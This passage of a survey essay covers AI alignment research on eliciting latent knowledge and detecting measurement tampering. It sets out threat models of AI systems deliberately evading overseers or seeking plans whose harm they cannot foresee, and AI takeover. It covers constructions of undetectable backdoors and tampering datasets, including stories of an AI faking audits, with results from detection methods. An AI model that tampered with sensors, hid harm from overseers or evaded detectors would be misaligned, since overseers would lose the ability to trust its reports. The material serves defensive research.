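So the same elicitation could in principle extend to a successor, provided the AI that builds it is trying to make an honest reporter. Relying on this requires settling what the AI is trying to do, which gives up one of ELK's attractions, since nobody has to settle that to ask whether a camera shows the real room. An owner can avoid depending on the AI's intentions by having people train and check the successor's reporter, but the work then has to wait until they finish.

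### Abilities that arise outside training

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubts that a reporter could keep up with a system that becomes capable very quickly. First, the new abilities may not come from gradient descent. Humanity's technology advanced suddenly through changes in culture, not genes, and an AI might likewise improve in ways that designers can't easily correct by adjusting its weights. Second, the AI's concepts may quickly become unintelligible to the reporter. Someone who scanned the brains of mammals throughout their evolution might decode the visual cortex and find the hunger instinct, and still be unprepared for humans. Soares suspects that a reporter able to follow such a mind would need abilities that arrive only with the dangerous systems.

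Christiano replied with four ways in which an AI might gain abilities that challenge ARC's plan:

- It might search internally for hypotheses or policies that work well.
- Patterns of thought that gain influence might spread inside it by a kind of natural selection, even if nothing in the system predicts that they will be useful.
- It might reason about how to think better.
- It might run new algorithms that bring risks of their own.

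Christiano thinks an internal search is very similar to the gradient descent outside it. Training has to reward the system for aligning the search, and an aligned search has to be nearly as easy to learn as an unaligned one. He doesn't see why either should be impossible. Natural selection is trickier, because the system has less control over it. In an extreme case, a network could be so large that some patterns of activity take over before any training. For the last two cases, Christiano relies on an already aligned AI trying to stay aligned. He concedes that it might fail, as people might when they build AI.

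For unintelligible concepts, Christiano considers a single step of gradient descent and asks how, given a good reporter before the step, one could find a good reporter after it, rather than how a reporter could decode a finished alien mind. This is a good answer for knowledge the model acquires through training, but it helps much less with knowledge the model acquires while running, which is why the appendix uses inner reporters.

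Christiano mainly objected that Soares had not described any particular computation on which a reporter would fail. Another participant replied that researchers who study only failures they can describe will systematically miss the unknown ones. Christiano answered that he was asking for concrete examples, not necessarily formal ones, and that existing strategies fail for more basic reasons than the one Soares has in mind. Christiano's approach seems a reasonable way to decide what to study next. But the absence of a described failure is weak evidence for an owner deciding whether to run a plan, because the planner may be better than any researcher at finding failures.

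### Harm that no part of the system worked out

Inspecting the planner reveals a theft only if the planner has worked out that its plan leads to one. In *Oversight Misses 100% of Thoughts The AI Does Not Think*, johnswentworth (2022) argues that an AI might do enormous harm without ever working out that it would. His example is the Hawaii chaff flower, a coastal plant that died out because people built on its habitat, without anyone needing to plot against it. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* accepts the same limit, acknowledging that informed oversight would not address accidental side effects that the AI didn't know about.

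A plan for the vault might stop the thief by pumping the air out of the building while a night watchman sleeps in a storeroom without cameras. The planner has worked out what happens to the thief, but no part of the system has considered the watchman. The diamond is safe and the cameras are live. Even the question about causal history gets the right answer, because the footage shows a diamond for the ordinary reason that the diamond is still there.

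A commenter called leogao distinguished three kinds of disaster. An AI may cause harm on purpose and try to get around its overseers. It may foresee the harm and not care, in which case ELK would reveal it. Or it may not foresee the harm, in which case solving ELK doesn't help. Some cases of this third kind are negligence, because the AI could have worked out the consequences, while others would happen even if it tried its hardest to avoid them. Leogao also noted that oversight could push a system from one kind to another. If an AI expects people to shut it down once they learn what its plan will do, it has a reason to find plans whose harm it can't foresee itself.

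The commenter Buck thought an accidental takeover much less likely than a deliberate one. People will be looking for signs that an AI is seizing power, so if they miss those signs, the most obvious explanation is that the AI prevented them from noticing. To do that, the AI would have to think about what people notice. Buck granted that a powerful enough AI could ignore human resistance, as people building a house can ignore the ants living on the site. johnswentworth agreed that this was the crux, and thought an AI would need only a small advantage to ignore resistance. For example, someone who understands how a policy gets made can go straight to the one or two officials who decide it, and never think about a protest outside a different building.

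Buck would also ask the AI, every five minutes if necessary, whether people would be happy with the results of its proposed action. Johnswentworth gave three ways this could fail. People might not ask, the AI might produce plausible text instead of consulting its model of the world, or people might not know which questions matter. They couldn't safely rely on the AI to tell them which questions matter, because they wouldn't know how to check its answer. Johnswentworth agreed with Ramana Kumar that people would use an honest reporter if it worked well. It would remove the second problem but leave the other two. For instance, Buck's question doesn't cover effects that people would hate but never notice.

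The commenter William_S suggested training the AI to find the missing questions by rewarding it for criticisms that convince people they would be unhappy with an action. The AI might learn to make good actions sound bad, so people would need further rounds of criticism or debate. William_S considered this hard but potentially tractable. In the vault example, a critic would only have to mention the watchman. The owner could then ask about him, and an honest "can't tell" would be enough to stop the plan.

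Donald Hobson doubted that a superhuman AI would overlook anything so important. He argued that if it removed all the oxygen from the air, its list of side effects would include human extinction, because extinction could affect its own goals. Johnswentworth answered "Lazy data structures", meaning programs that compute a value only when something needs it. Hobson replied that the AI would still have to consider extinction unless some very general rule already covered it. He is probably right about extinction, because it would change almost everything else the AI has to predict, but a watchman in a storeroom may change nothing that the planner needs to know.

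Rohin Shah argued that a misaligned AI leaves evidence in the plans it passes over, even if it never thinks about deception. The easiest way to get more resources is often to ask for them, but asking may reveal that the AI is misaligned. If it keeps choosing harder plans that reveal less, it must be taking its overseers into account, or training must have given it habits that do so. Overseers who watch the training may notice this, although Shah was less confident about an AI running on computers that nobody oversees.

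A brute-force search can produce the same pattern without any thought or habit, because it rejects plans whose thefts show on camera and keeps those whose thefts don't. The owner can check for this in the list of rejected plans. If thousands of them lost the diamond in plain view, and the winner differs mainly in what the camera shows, the owner has a reason to reject it that neither the predictor nor the planner could have reported. The list offers no similar evidence about the watchman, because no plan gained or lost points for what happened to him.

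## Can faked footage always be told from real footage?

Every check so far assumes that a predictor forecasts faked footage by a different calculation from the one it uses for real footage, and that the difference is detectable. But a predictor might use the same calculation for both. Its forecasts could be correct even though no procedure could tell, in a reasonable time, whether a given forecast was of a real diamond or a fake. Christiano raised this possibility in 2022, with an example from number theory.

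### A test that some composite numbers pass

The Fermat test checks whether a whole number *n* is prime without looking for its factors. You pick a random smaller number *a*, divide *aⁿ* by *n*, and pass *n* if the remainder is *a*. Repeated squaring makes this quick even when *n* has hundreds of digits. Every prime passes, and almost every composite number fails for most choices of *a*. However, a few composites, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every *a*. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17.

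To see why it passes, start from Fermat's theorem that if *p* is prime and doesn't divide *a*, then *a*^(*p* − 1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by *p*. So *a*², *a*¹⁰ and *a*¹⁶ leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 3, 11 and 17 respectively. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16,

*a*⁵⁶¹ = *a* × (*a*²)²⁸⁰ = *a* × (*a*¹⁰)⁵⁶ = *a* × (*a*¹⁶)³⁵

Therefore *a*⁵⁶¹ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by 3, 11 or 17. (If one of these primes divides *a*, both remainders are 0.) They must then also leave the same remainder when divided by the product of these primes, 561. Unlike a prime, which passes because it is prime, 561 passes because three separate divisibility conditions happen to hold.

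The two reasons are quite different, but the test follows the same steps in both cases. With *a* = 2, it squares the latest remainder at each step, sometimes doubles the result, and compares the last number with the first.

| Number tested | Remainders along the way | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 563 (prime) | 2, 4, 16, 256, 456, 378, 445, 412, 562, 2 | Pass |
| 561 (3 × 11 × 17) | 2, 4, 16, 256, 359, 263, 166, 67, 1, 2 | Pass |

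In Christiano's analogy, a number that passes the test is like a plan predicted to make the cameras show what people want to see. Primes are like plans that really achieve what people want, and Carmichael numbers are like plans that tamper with the sensors.

There are 1,229 primes and only 7 Carmichael numbers below 10,000, so 99.4% of the numbers in that range that pass for every *a* are prime. That percentage can fall when a planner searches for a passing number that also meets some other condition. If the number has to be a multiple of 17 and larger than 17, the only candidates below 10,000 are 561, 1,105 and 2,465, all composite. This condition obviously excludes primes, but in the vault, a condition such as "costs less than $100" might exclude every honest plan without anybody noticing.

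An honest reporter attached to this test could only say that a passing number is very probably prime. Asking about the feed instead wouldn't help, because the predictor here has nothing that distinguishes the two cases, whereas the lazy predictor had to determine that the cameras were cut off.

### Why better training would not help

Suppose that no efficient procedure can tell tampering from success in the vault. There may then be no truthful reporter that can run within the available computation, in which case gradient descent can't find one under any training loss. The strategies in the 2021 ELK report wouldn't help, because they all try to design a loss that a truthful reporter would keep low.

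Mechanistic anomaly detection and having engineers study the network would both fail for the same reason. The engineers could understand every step and still be unable to tell which cause was responsible. Christiano also considers debate, in which AI systems argue before a human judge. Debate would fail if the best way to plan relies on the same opaque predictor, though the result might be a less capable system rather than a tampered vault.

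The system would still be choosing effective plans that lose the diamond, even if one could say this isn't a failure of ELK because the predictor doesn't know about the tampering. Christiano warns against taking comfort in that argument while nobody has a clear definition of "know".

### Is tampering really like this?

Better tests for primes do exist. The Rabin–Miller test uses the fact that if *n* is prime, only 1 and *n* − 1, among the numbers below *n*, have squares that leave a remainder of 1 when divided by *n*. In the row for 561, the number before the 1 is 67, and 67² = 4,489 = 8 × 561 + 1, so 561 can't be prime. The Fermat test's working already contained this evidence, but only someone who knew the fact about squares would recognise it. Another test treats *X* as an unknown and checks whether (*a* + *X*)ⁿ and *a*ⁿ + *X*ⁿ leave the same remainders, as they must for a prime.

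Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that nobody knows how to distinguish efficiently. This is only weak evidence that distinct mechanisms are always distinguishable, because the claim covers every possible program and nobody has defined "distinct mechanism" precisely. He guessed a 20% chance that some formal version of the claim is both true and enough to rule out sensor tampering.

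Tampering may also differ from primality in a way that helps the owner. A theft has many parts, such as a door opening and a screen going up in front of a lens, while being prime is more like a single fact. A predictor that forecasts footage by working through events in the room should differ internally when those events differ. One commenter suggested that this might even be provable for any sufficiently capable model, and Christiano agreed that a model without such differences would be bizarre. This seems to be the best reason for optimism, though it is weaker for a predictor that uses shortcuts instead of working through the events.

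The same commenter had at first argued that a system trained without any Carmichael numbers can't learn to recognise one, so developers should catch the fakes and retrain it. Christiano answered that the system doesn't need to recognise a trick to use it, because it can generate candidates at random until one passes.

His main hope is still to show that different mechanisms can be distinguished, but he sketches three fallbacks:

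- **Make tampering harder than the task.** Designers could install many redundant sensors and have AI systems look for ways to defeat them. They would reject a plan if its record showed any avoidable oddity. Christiano worries that a "sensor reading" might in practice mean whatever ends up in a data center, where a successful attacker could erase it. He is also uneasy about a world in which only physical force keeps the most capable systems from tampering.
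- **Make accidental tampering very unlikely.** If random plans almost never fool the sensors, only a planner that aims at tampering will find a plan that does. Designers would then have to show that such a planner can distinguish tampering from success even if the predictor can't. Christiano considers this the main gap, because a planner might also succeed without making the distinction.
- **Check that the AI understands the situation.** Designers would define knowledge well enough to detect any tampering the AI knows about, then verify that it knows enough for this to matter. For example, they could monitor how hard it is to train the AI to answer questions about the world, and stop relying on it if this became much harder.

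The second fallback is promising against a brute-force search, since a plan should rarely fool every sensor by luck. But a plan can also build a separate AI to do the tampering, which may take much less luck.

### Finding a distinguisher that exists

Pierre de Fermat stated his little theorem in 1640, but people had no fast, reliable general test for primes until the 1970s. For more than three centuries, an efficient distinguisher existed in the mathematical sense, but nobody could use it. A vault owner in that position would be as likely to lose the diamond as if no distinguisher existed.

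For a particular model and input, there may be an efficient procedure that identifies which mechanism produced the output. A stronger claim is that some efficient method can construct such a procedure for any model. Christiano thinks the stronger claim is false, because somebody could scramble a program so thoroughly that its code reveals nothing useful about how it works. He hopes that a weaker version holds, in which the method also receives advice that is no harder to learn than the model was. If training can find a scrambled program, perhaps it can find the key to unscrambling it just as easily.

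For primes, the advice might be a short instruction to replace certain fixed parts of the Fermat test with random ones to make it a better test. Christiano didn't know of such an instruction. A general method that produced one would rediscover something about primes without being given further facts about numbers, which he calls a tall order.

Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* gives some reason for hope. With a formal definition of an explanation and a way to check one, finding an explanation becomes a search in which each candidate is easy to score, though the search itself may still be hard.

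### A game with a hidden trigger

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, prove when a defender can detect one kind of hidden behavior. A backdoor is a change to a program that makes it behave differently on a secret input, the trigger. The game concerns functions that answer 0 or 1, all from a class *F* that both players know:

1. The attacker chooses a function *f* from *F* and a distribution of inputs.
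2. Chance draws the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function *f*\* from *F*. It must give a different answer from *f* on the trigger, but may differ from *f* on at most a fraction ε of inputs, weighted by the distribution.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either *f* with a fresh random input or *f*\* with the trigger, and has to say which.

The defender can read the whole program and see its answers on random inputs. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if the defender has a strategy that wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker. The attacker must choose *f* before seeing the trigger. Otherwise, they could put an oddity into *f* and present its removal as the backdoor, so the two cases could look exactly alike.

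With unlimited computing time, the defender's best confidence is 1 minus a constant multiple of ε times the VC dimension of *F*, or one half if that is larger. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set of inputs that functions in *F* can label in every possible way. The defender can achieve this confidence by learning. If ε is 1 in 10,000, for example, the defender takes up to 2,000 random inputs with the program's answers, predicts from them what the answer on the suspicious input should be, and repeats this with new samples. Each sample has at most a 20% chance of including an input that the attacker changed, so a majority vote usually recovers the original answer.

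That method can take exponential time. But if a class is efficiently learnable, meaning that a fast algorithm can find a nearly correct function from random examples, it is also efficiently defendable. An efficiently defendable class isn't always efficiently learnable.

| Functions | Can a fast defender win? | What the result assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Any efficiently learnable class | Yes | Nothing further |
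| Certain random functions that nobody can learn efficiently | Yes | Every program can consult the same source of random answers |
| Decision trees of moderate size | Yes, in about the time it takes to run one tree | All inputs are equally likely |
| All circuits of moderate size | No | Two cryptographic tools exist |

A decision tree checks one input bit at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. Suppose each tree has at most 1,000 leaves, and that *f* and *f*\* disagree on at most one input in 2⁶⁰. The trigger's paths through the two trees must together include at least 60 checks, because otherwise too many inputs would follow both paths and get different answers. So at least one path has 30 or more checks. A random input has less than a one in a million chance of following such a long path in *f*, so the long path is almost certainly in *f*\*. The defender only has to run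 the tree once and reject any input that takes 30 or more checks.

Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defense, because it examines how the program reaches its answer. They knew of no efficient algorithm that learns such trees from random examples alone. A similar idea can fail for logical formulas. Thomas Read found a formula that has a trigger even though each of its gates receives every possible pattern of inputs at least one-eighth of the time. No gate does anything unusual on the trigger, much as no remainder in the Fermat test looks unusual. Rewriting this formula does, however, expose the trigger.

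The negative result for circuits relies on one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and on indistinguishability obfuscation, which rewrites programs so that nobody can efficiently tell apart two that behave identically. The attacker starts with a program that uses a secret key to produce answers that look like coin flips. After a trigger is chosen at random, the attacker replaces the key with a damaged one that works on every input except the trigger, adds the opposite answer for the trigger, and obfuscates the whole program. A defender limited to polynomial time can do essentially no better than guess. Anyone with the original key could compute the right answer and detect the change at once, so a distinguisher exists, but the defender can't find it.

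### From the game to the vault

To apply the game to the vault, let *f* represent whether the diamond is really there and *f*\* whether the footage will show it. The two agree on nearly all ordinary plans, and the trigger is a plan that tampers with the cameras. As in the game, the owner only has to judge the plan in front of them. This is easier than certifying the whole predictor in advance, because cryptographers have shown how to build backdoors that nobody can detect unless they are given a suspicious input.

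The differences mostly favor the attacker:

- Chance draws the trigger in the game, but a planner can search for a plan on which an already trained predictor goes wrong.
- The game assumes that *f* belongs to the same class as *f*\*. For the class of moderate-sized circuits, this means that a small program for the truth exists, and the Fermat example puts exactly that in doubt.
- Relearning the function from examples may not help if a similar learning process produced the faulty model.

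The positive theorems therefore don't show that an owner can detect tampering. The negative theorem is also less alarming than it looks, because ordinary training is unlikely to produce a cryptographic construction by accident. A trained network could still be hard to interpret, though not in the strict cryptographic sense. Christiano and colleagues suggest that access to the training data and the whole training process might then help a defender, as the key would in the cryptographic case. The Alignment Research Center has since built its plans around this idea. It wants to record each new structure as training adds it to the weights, because analyzing only the finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case, where the network is adversarially obfuscated.

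### Does every unlikely behavior have an explanation?

The computational no-coincidence conjecture, which the Alignment Research Center formulated in 2025, states the belief that surprising patterns have reasons as a claim about circuits. It concerns reversible circuits, which never send two inputs to the same output, with 3*n* input bits and 3*n* output bits. Such a circuit has the surprising property if no input ending in *n* zeros gives an output ending in *n* zeros.

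For *n* = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros. If the circuit behaves like a random shuffle, each of these inputs has a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing an output that also ends in ten zeros. You would then expect about a thousand such outputs, and the chance of getting none is about 1 in 10⁴⁴⁵. Some circuits do produce none for a simple reason. For example, a circuit that flips every bit turns the ten final zeros into ones.

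According to the conjecture, a fast checking program exists that takes a circuit and a short piece of advice, and meets two conditions:

- For every circuit with the property, some advice makes the checker accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no advice does.

The checker may accept some circuits that lack the property, so the advice is more like a good argument than a proof. Replacing 99% with 100% would make the conjecture equivalent to NP = coNP, which most complexity theorists think is false. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, under a plausible extra assumption, the conjecture implies arbitrarily stronger versions of itself.

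Random reversible circuits are quite unlike neural networks. In *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture*, Dunbar and Aaronson (2025) looked for random networks whose outputs are nearly independent, so that a similar property would be just as surprising in them. Using an approximation for wide networks, they proved that the outputs are nearly independent when the activation function, which each unit applies to its input, is nonlinear and averages zero over inputs drawn from a bell curve.

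The common function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has an average output above zero, but subtracting about 0.4 from the output makes the average zero. Under Dunbar and Aaronson's formula, two signals with a correlation of 0.5 have correlations of 0.61, 0.68 and 0.74 after one, two and three more layers of ReLU, but 0.43, 0.36 and 0.29 with the shifted version. They propose studying networks that use the shifted version, with the surprising property that no input in a chosen set makes every output negative.

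If the conjecture is true, Dunbar and Aaronson would take it as evidence that rare behaviors leave detectable structure. If it is false, inscrutable circuits may be common, and Dunbar and Aaronson would expect to find some inside AI models. The Alignment Research Center says it might change its research direction if the conjecture is refuted. It doesn't expect a proof, because it thinks the conjecture, if true, probably can't be proved from the standard axioms of mathematics, but someone might still find a checker that seems to work.

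Even with a working checker, the owner would still have to find suitable advice, because the conjecture is only that such advice exists. The conjecture also concerns a circuit's behavior over a whole set of inputs, not the cause of one forecast, and it covers random circuits, whereas training selects networks for what they do. In the Alignment Research Center's 2026 account of the agenda, Mike Winer writes that ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding such structure and using it to correct an estimate. He thinks good toy examples would be a huge win, and that continued failure to find them would be "a huge red flag".

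## What experiments on tampered measurements have found

No one has proved mathematically whether an ordinary trained network uses different calculations to predict faked and genuine footage, but researchers can test this on small models. Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published the first such experiments in *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduces four text datasets. Each example includes several yes-or-no measurements of whether something happened, and in some examples all of the measurements are wrong.

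The examples fall into two sets. In the trusted set, the measurements always match the truth, as they would for plans simple enough for people to follow. The untrusted set is larger and has harder examples. Some of its measurements are wrong, and whoever trains the detector doesn't know which. When every measurement is positive, Roger and colleagues call the example a real positive if the measured outcome happened and a fake positive if it didn't.

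A language model first learns to predict the measurements, including the wrong ones, so it serves as the predictor. Each detection method then turns this model into a detector meant to score real positives higher than fake ones, without access to the true answers for the untrusted set. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen real positive scores higher than a randomly chosen fake. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

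### A vault made of code

In the collection modelled on the SmartVault, the vault is a list in a short Python program that starts with one object, a diamond. A "protector" takes one to four actions and a "robber" three to five. The program then runs three tests: whether the shiniest object is as shiny as a diamond, whether the hardest is as hard as a diamond, and whether the word "Diamond" appears when the program prints the vault. The true answer is whether the diamond is still in the list.

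Here are four simplified programs. In all of them, the robber removes the last object in the list.

| What the protector does | Left in the vault | Shine test | Hardness test | Name test | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Nothing | Fail | Fail | Fail | Negative |
| Adds shiny glass after the diamond | Diamond | Pass | Pass | Pass | Real positive |
| Rigs the shine and name tests, puts a hard rock before the diamond | Rock | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fake positive |
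| Rigs the shine and name tests only | Nothing | Pass | Fail | Pass | Inconsistent |

The glass is a decoy that the robber takes instead of the diamond. In the third program, the robber takes the diamond, but the rock passes the hardness test and the two rigged tests show a diamond whatever the vault contains. Without the rock, the same trick fails and the test results contradict each other.

Roger and colleagues wrote 29 easy action templates, which never produce a fake positive, and 76 hard ones. The training data has 5,000 trusted programs and 20,000 untrusted ones, of which 10% are fake positives, 40% are real positives and 15% have inconsistent measurements. Fake positives make up 40% of the final test to make the scores more precise.

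The final test leaves out programs in which the diamond is safe but at least one measurement would have been positive even without it. These programs made up half of the generated data and resemble the case where the plan installs a simulated feed but no thief comes. A diamond detector should accept them, while a tampering detector should reject them. Roger and colleagues would be satisfied with either detector, since both remove the incentive to tamper. But the scores don't distinguish between the two, which would matter to an owner who wants to keep harmless plans.

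### Seven ways to catch a fake

Most of the methods use a probe, a small classifier that reads a network's internal activations.

| Method | What it does | Why it might work |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted fine-tuning | Trains the whole model on trusted examples only | The truth may be easier to learn than the test results |
| Untrusted fine-tuning | Trains the whole model to predict measurements on both sets | The model may be less confident about faked results |
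| Trusted probe | Trains a probe on the predictor, using trusted examples | The predictor may already represent the truth |
| Evidence of tampering | Trains a probe to tell trusted examples from untrusted ones with inconsistent measurements | Successful tampering may resemble failed tampering inside the model |
| Dirtiness probe | Trains a probe to tell trusted positives from untrusted positives | Fakes may look stranger than real successes |
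| Concept erasure | Removes the activations' information about whether every test passes, then trains a probe on trusted examples | What remains may include the truth |
| Exclusion fine-tuning | Trains the model on individual measurements everywhere, but not on the overall verdict for untrusted examples that pass every test | The verdict may come to depend on the diamond |

The two kinds of fine-tuning at the top are baselines that a better method should beat. To estimate an upper bound on performance, Roger and colleagues trained other detectors on the true answers, which nobody would have in practice.

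On the vault, the evidence-of-tampering probe scored 0.93, the dirtiness probe 0.91 and exclusion fine-tuning 0.89, all better than the baselines. These methods fall well short of the ceiling according to the paper's results section, but come close to it according to its summary table. Exclusion fine-tuning probably doesn't work for the intended reason, because leaving untrusted positives out of the training for the verdict scored 0.90 without the extra step that was supposed to help.

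An owner also needs a cutoff score below which to reject a plan. Roger and colleagues set one without using the true answers, by assuming that the scores formed two overlapping bell curves, one for fakes and one for real successes. They aimed to let 5% of the fakes through. The evidence-of-tampering probe let through 3.8% and the dirtiness probe 3.5%, both close to the target. But a planner can try many plans, and if it tried 100 unrelated fakes against a detector that misses 3.8% of them, the chance of at least one getting through would be about 98%.

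It is also unclear from the vault results whether the model understood the programs. When Roger and colleagues replaced Python's keywords and other common words with random letters, the model predicted the measurements almost as well as before, and the detectors' scores were similar. This suggests that the model mostly learned patterns in this particular collection and made little use of what it knew about code.

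### Stories, rewritten text and faulty programs

The second collection consists of stories written by the language model GPT-4 about an AI that has to earn a certain profit by a deadline. An auditor will check the bank's website, phone the bank and examine the transactions. In some stories the AI earns the money, and in others it plans to fake all three checks. GPT-4 also predicts what the auditor would find, which serves as the measurements, and whether the money would really be there, which serves as the "truth". To make the task harder, many of the AIs that earn the profit do so by hacking or forgery, so suspicious words alone don't show that the checks were faked.

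The evidence-of-tampering probe did best here, with a score reported in later work as 0.86, while the ceiling was close to perfect. The trusted probe scored well below 0.5, which means it tended to score fakes higher than real successes. It had learned something that matched the truth in the simple trusted stories but tended to be the opposite of the truth in the harder ones.

Even the best method failed on one variant, in which Roger and colleagues added a passage to each story stating whether the auditor would find evidence of tampering. The probe's score fell sharply, probably because the probe had learned to detect whether the auditor would find evidence rather than whether tampering took place. The two differ when a cover-up succeeds and leaves no evidence. This is much like the mistake of the human simulator, and it arose in an ordinary model without anyone designing it. Training the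 whole model on the same task instead brought the score back to between 0.90 and 0.95 for some versions.

Results were worse on the other two collections. One consists of texts with lists of instructions for rewriting them, such as adding a joyful passage if the text is technical. The detector has to decide whether the condition in the last instruction holds. The measurements record whether the rewritten text contains positive emotions, predictions and a reference to a movie. The last instruction would add all three, but other instructions can add them too. The evidence-of-tampering and dirtiness probes beat the baselines but stayed well below the ceiling.

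In the last collection, the task is to judge whether a computer program is correct, and the measurements are the results of its tests. For example, a function meant to add two numbers might just double the first one, which would still pass if the tests were 1 + 1 and 2 + 2. This is the most realistic of the four tasks, except that the model could see the tests in advance. No method beat the simplest baselines. The model predicted test results poorly, which limited every method.

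Neither of these collections contains the strong evidence that a failed attempt at tampering can leave behind. The methods worked much better on the vault and the stories, which do contain it. Two successes and two failures can't establish the cause, especially since the tasks also differed in difficulty. But the pattern supports the idea that incomplete deceptions tend to be visible, which is the basis of ARC's proposal to carry out half of a cover-up. An owner would therefore want sensors that an attacker must defeat separately, and records of failed attacks.

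### Training two detectors to disagree

Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, used the vault and the stories again to test a method that doesn't need those records. Two quite different reporters can match every label, so the method deliberately trains both.

The method, called ACE, trains two classifiers to give the right answer on the trusted examples. It also uses untrusted examples, which have no labels or measurements. It finds the ones on which the two classifiers already disagree most and trains them to disagree more confidently there, while leaving them free to agree elsewhere. If this works, one classifier ends up predicting whether the diamond is safe and the other whether the tests pass. A safe diamond nearly always passes the tests, so when the two disagree, the one that outputs "no" should be the diamond classifier.

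The evidence-of-tampering probe was still the best method on both the vault and the stories, but ACE came within 1% of it on the vault and clearly beat the baselines on the stories. The probe scored 0.985 on the vault and 0.961 on the stories, up from earlier figures that Daniels and colleagues give as 0.95 and 0.86. They suspect that small differences in how they trained the predictor explain the change, and they warn against comparing the two sets of scores directly. If they are right about the cause, the ten-point gain on the stories would suggest that the probe is sensitive to uncontrolled details of training.

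ACE should still work against an attacker who never fails, because it doesn't rely on inconsistent measurements. However, it requires an estimate of the minimum rate at which the tests are wrong about the diamond. Daniels and colleagues used 10%, which was about the true rate of fakes in this data. A real owner wouldn't know that rate, although Daniels and colleagues found in other experiments that the loss on held-out data gives some indication when the estimate is too high. The classifiers may also learn to disagree about something irrelevant, such as the length of the program.

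### Models that answer as Alice or Bob

Another group tested whether a detector can recognize unusual internal behavior without any examples of it. Mechanistic anomaly detection aims to do this, but the group used statistical measures of unusualness instead of the explanations ARC wants.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for “Quirky” Language Models*, trained the language models Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer questions as well as they could when the prompt contained the name Alice and, when it contained the name Bob, to use a rule of thumb that was right only some of the time. The questions covered arithmetic, city populations, the sentiment of texts and several other subjects.

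The detectors learned what was normal from easy questions with Alice's name. The researchers then tested them on hard questions with both kinds of prompt. In an earlier version of the task, a detector could succeed just by detecting that the name wasn't Alice. Johnston and colleagues therefore used 16 names for each character and tested the detectors on names they hadn't been trained on. Scores fell on most subjects, sharply on some, so part of the earlier success had come from the names.

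Researchers have tried many kinds of detector. Some measured how far the model's activations were from those on trusted questions, allowing for normal variation. Others estimated how much each part of the network influenced the answer. Still others used a second network to split the activations into thousands of features, then counted those that had never been active on trusted questions.

This table gives the average AUROC over the detectors, and the best result in brackets, for four of the subjects:

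| Subject | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 (1.00) | 0.93 (1.00) |
| Squaring | 0.96 (0.98) | 0.97 (1.00) |
| City populations | 0.91 (0.99) | 0.49 (0.58) |
| Sentiment | 0.49 (0.76) | 0.53 (0.74) |

On arithmetic, at least one detector was nearly perfect for both models. On city populations, detectors that worked well on Mistral were close to chance on Llama, the more capable of the two. Detectors also scored low on Llama for some other subjects because it never properly learned to act differently for Bob on them. But it did learn to do so for populations and sentiment, and the detectors still missed it. Two models are too few to show whether detection gets harder as models improve.

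The best results also overstate performance, because Johnston and colleagues needed the answers to identify the best detector. Averaged over subjects, the best single detector that had seen only trusted data scored 0.85 on Mistral and 0.76 on Llama. Detectors that could also study the unlabelled test questions as a group reached 0.94 and 0.79. Studying the questions as a group is useful if an owner can review a batch of plans and improve the detector over time, but it doesn't help with the first theft.

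Detectors that read activations mostly succeeded and failed on the same subjects, whatever calculation they used. Detectors that estimated influence on the answer sometimes did modestly better than chance on subjects where the first kind had failed completely. Simply combining the two kinds didn't improve the scores.

Most of the detectors also recognized Bob about as well when his answer was right as when it was wrong. They were detecting a different way of working, as an anomaly detector should, but one that can still produce a correct answer. In a vault, a detector like this would stop some good plans along with the bad ones. Johnston and colleagues conclude that such methods may be useful where the stakes are low but need to improve before anyone relies on them where the stakes are high.

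### From questions people can check to those they can't

The owner can label only easy cases, so a reporter trained on them has to generalize to hard ones. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested two approaches. One trains a probe on easy questions with known answers, in this case which of two numbers is larger, and applies it to harder questions. The other uses no labels and may, for example, look for a pattern in the activations that gives confident, opposite scores to a statement and its denial, since exactly one of them is true.

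Both approaches had done well on standard tests. Canavan and colleagues suspected that those tests were too easy, so they built data with three complications that the vault's owner would also face.

The first difficulty is that something else may stand out to the model more than the truth. Some math problems included a remark that a character agreed with one of the solutions, whether or not it was correct. Others had a solution with altered punctuation or tense. The more the added feature stood out to the model, the worse the methods performed. Most methods sorted statements from politicians by political leaning, even if the prompt asked whether the statements were accurate. What people believe is likely to be a prominent feature too, so a method that finds whatever stands out may find the human simulator.

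Real data may also consist mostly of safe examples. Canavan and colleagues trained detectors of malicious computer commands on data in which 50%, 99% or all of the commands were safe. Most of a vault's past plans would probably be safe too, and the owner wouldn't know the proportion.

Finally, there are some questions the model can't answer. Canavan and colleagues mixed math solutions with political opinions, and a good method should give the opinions middling scores. An owner likewise needs a reporter attached to a lazy predictor to give middling scores on questions the predictor can't answer.

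No method did reliably well on any of the three. Combining several detectors, or training on both easy questions and unlabelled hard ones, sometimes helped but didn't solve the problem. These results come from Llama 3.1 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, which had to judge each statement without first reasoning in writing. Much stronger models now exist and may represent truth more clearly, but the experiment provides no evidence that they do.

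*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) gives a simple example of what methods without labels can't recover. The researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun, and asked a model to judge which of two poems was better. Their method searches for a set of answers that fit together and that the model can easily predict from one another. It did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model connected good poetry with the sun. Such a method can find a concept the model already uses, but it can't specify which concept the owner has in mind.

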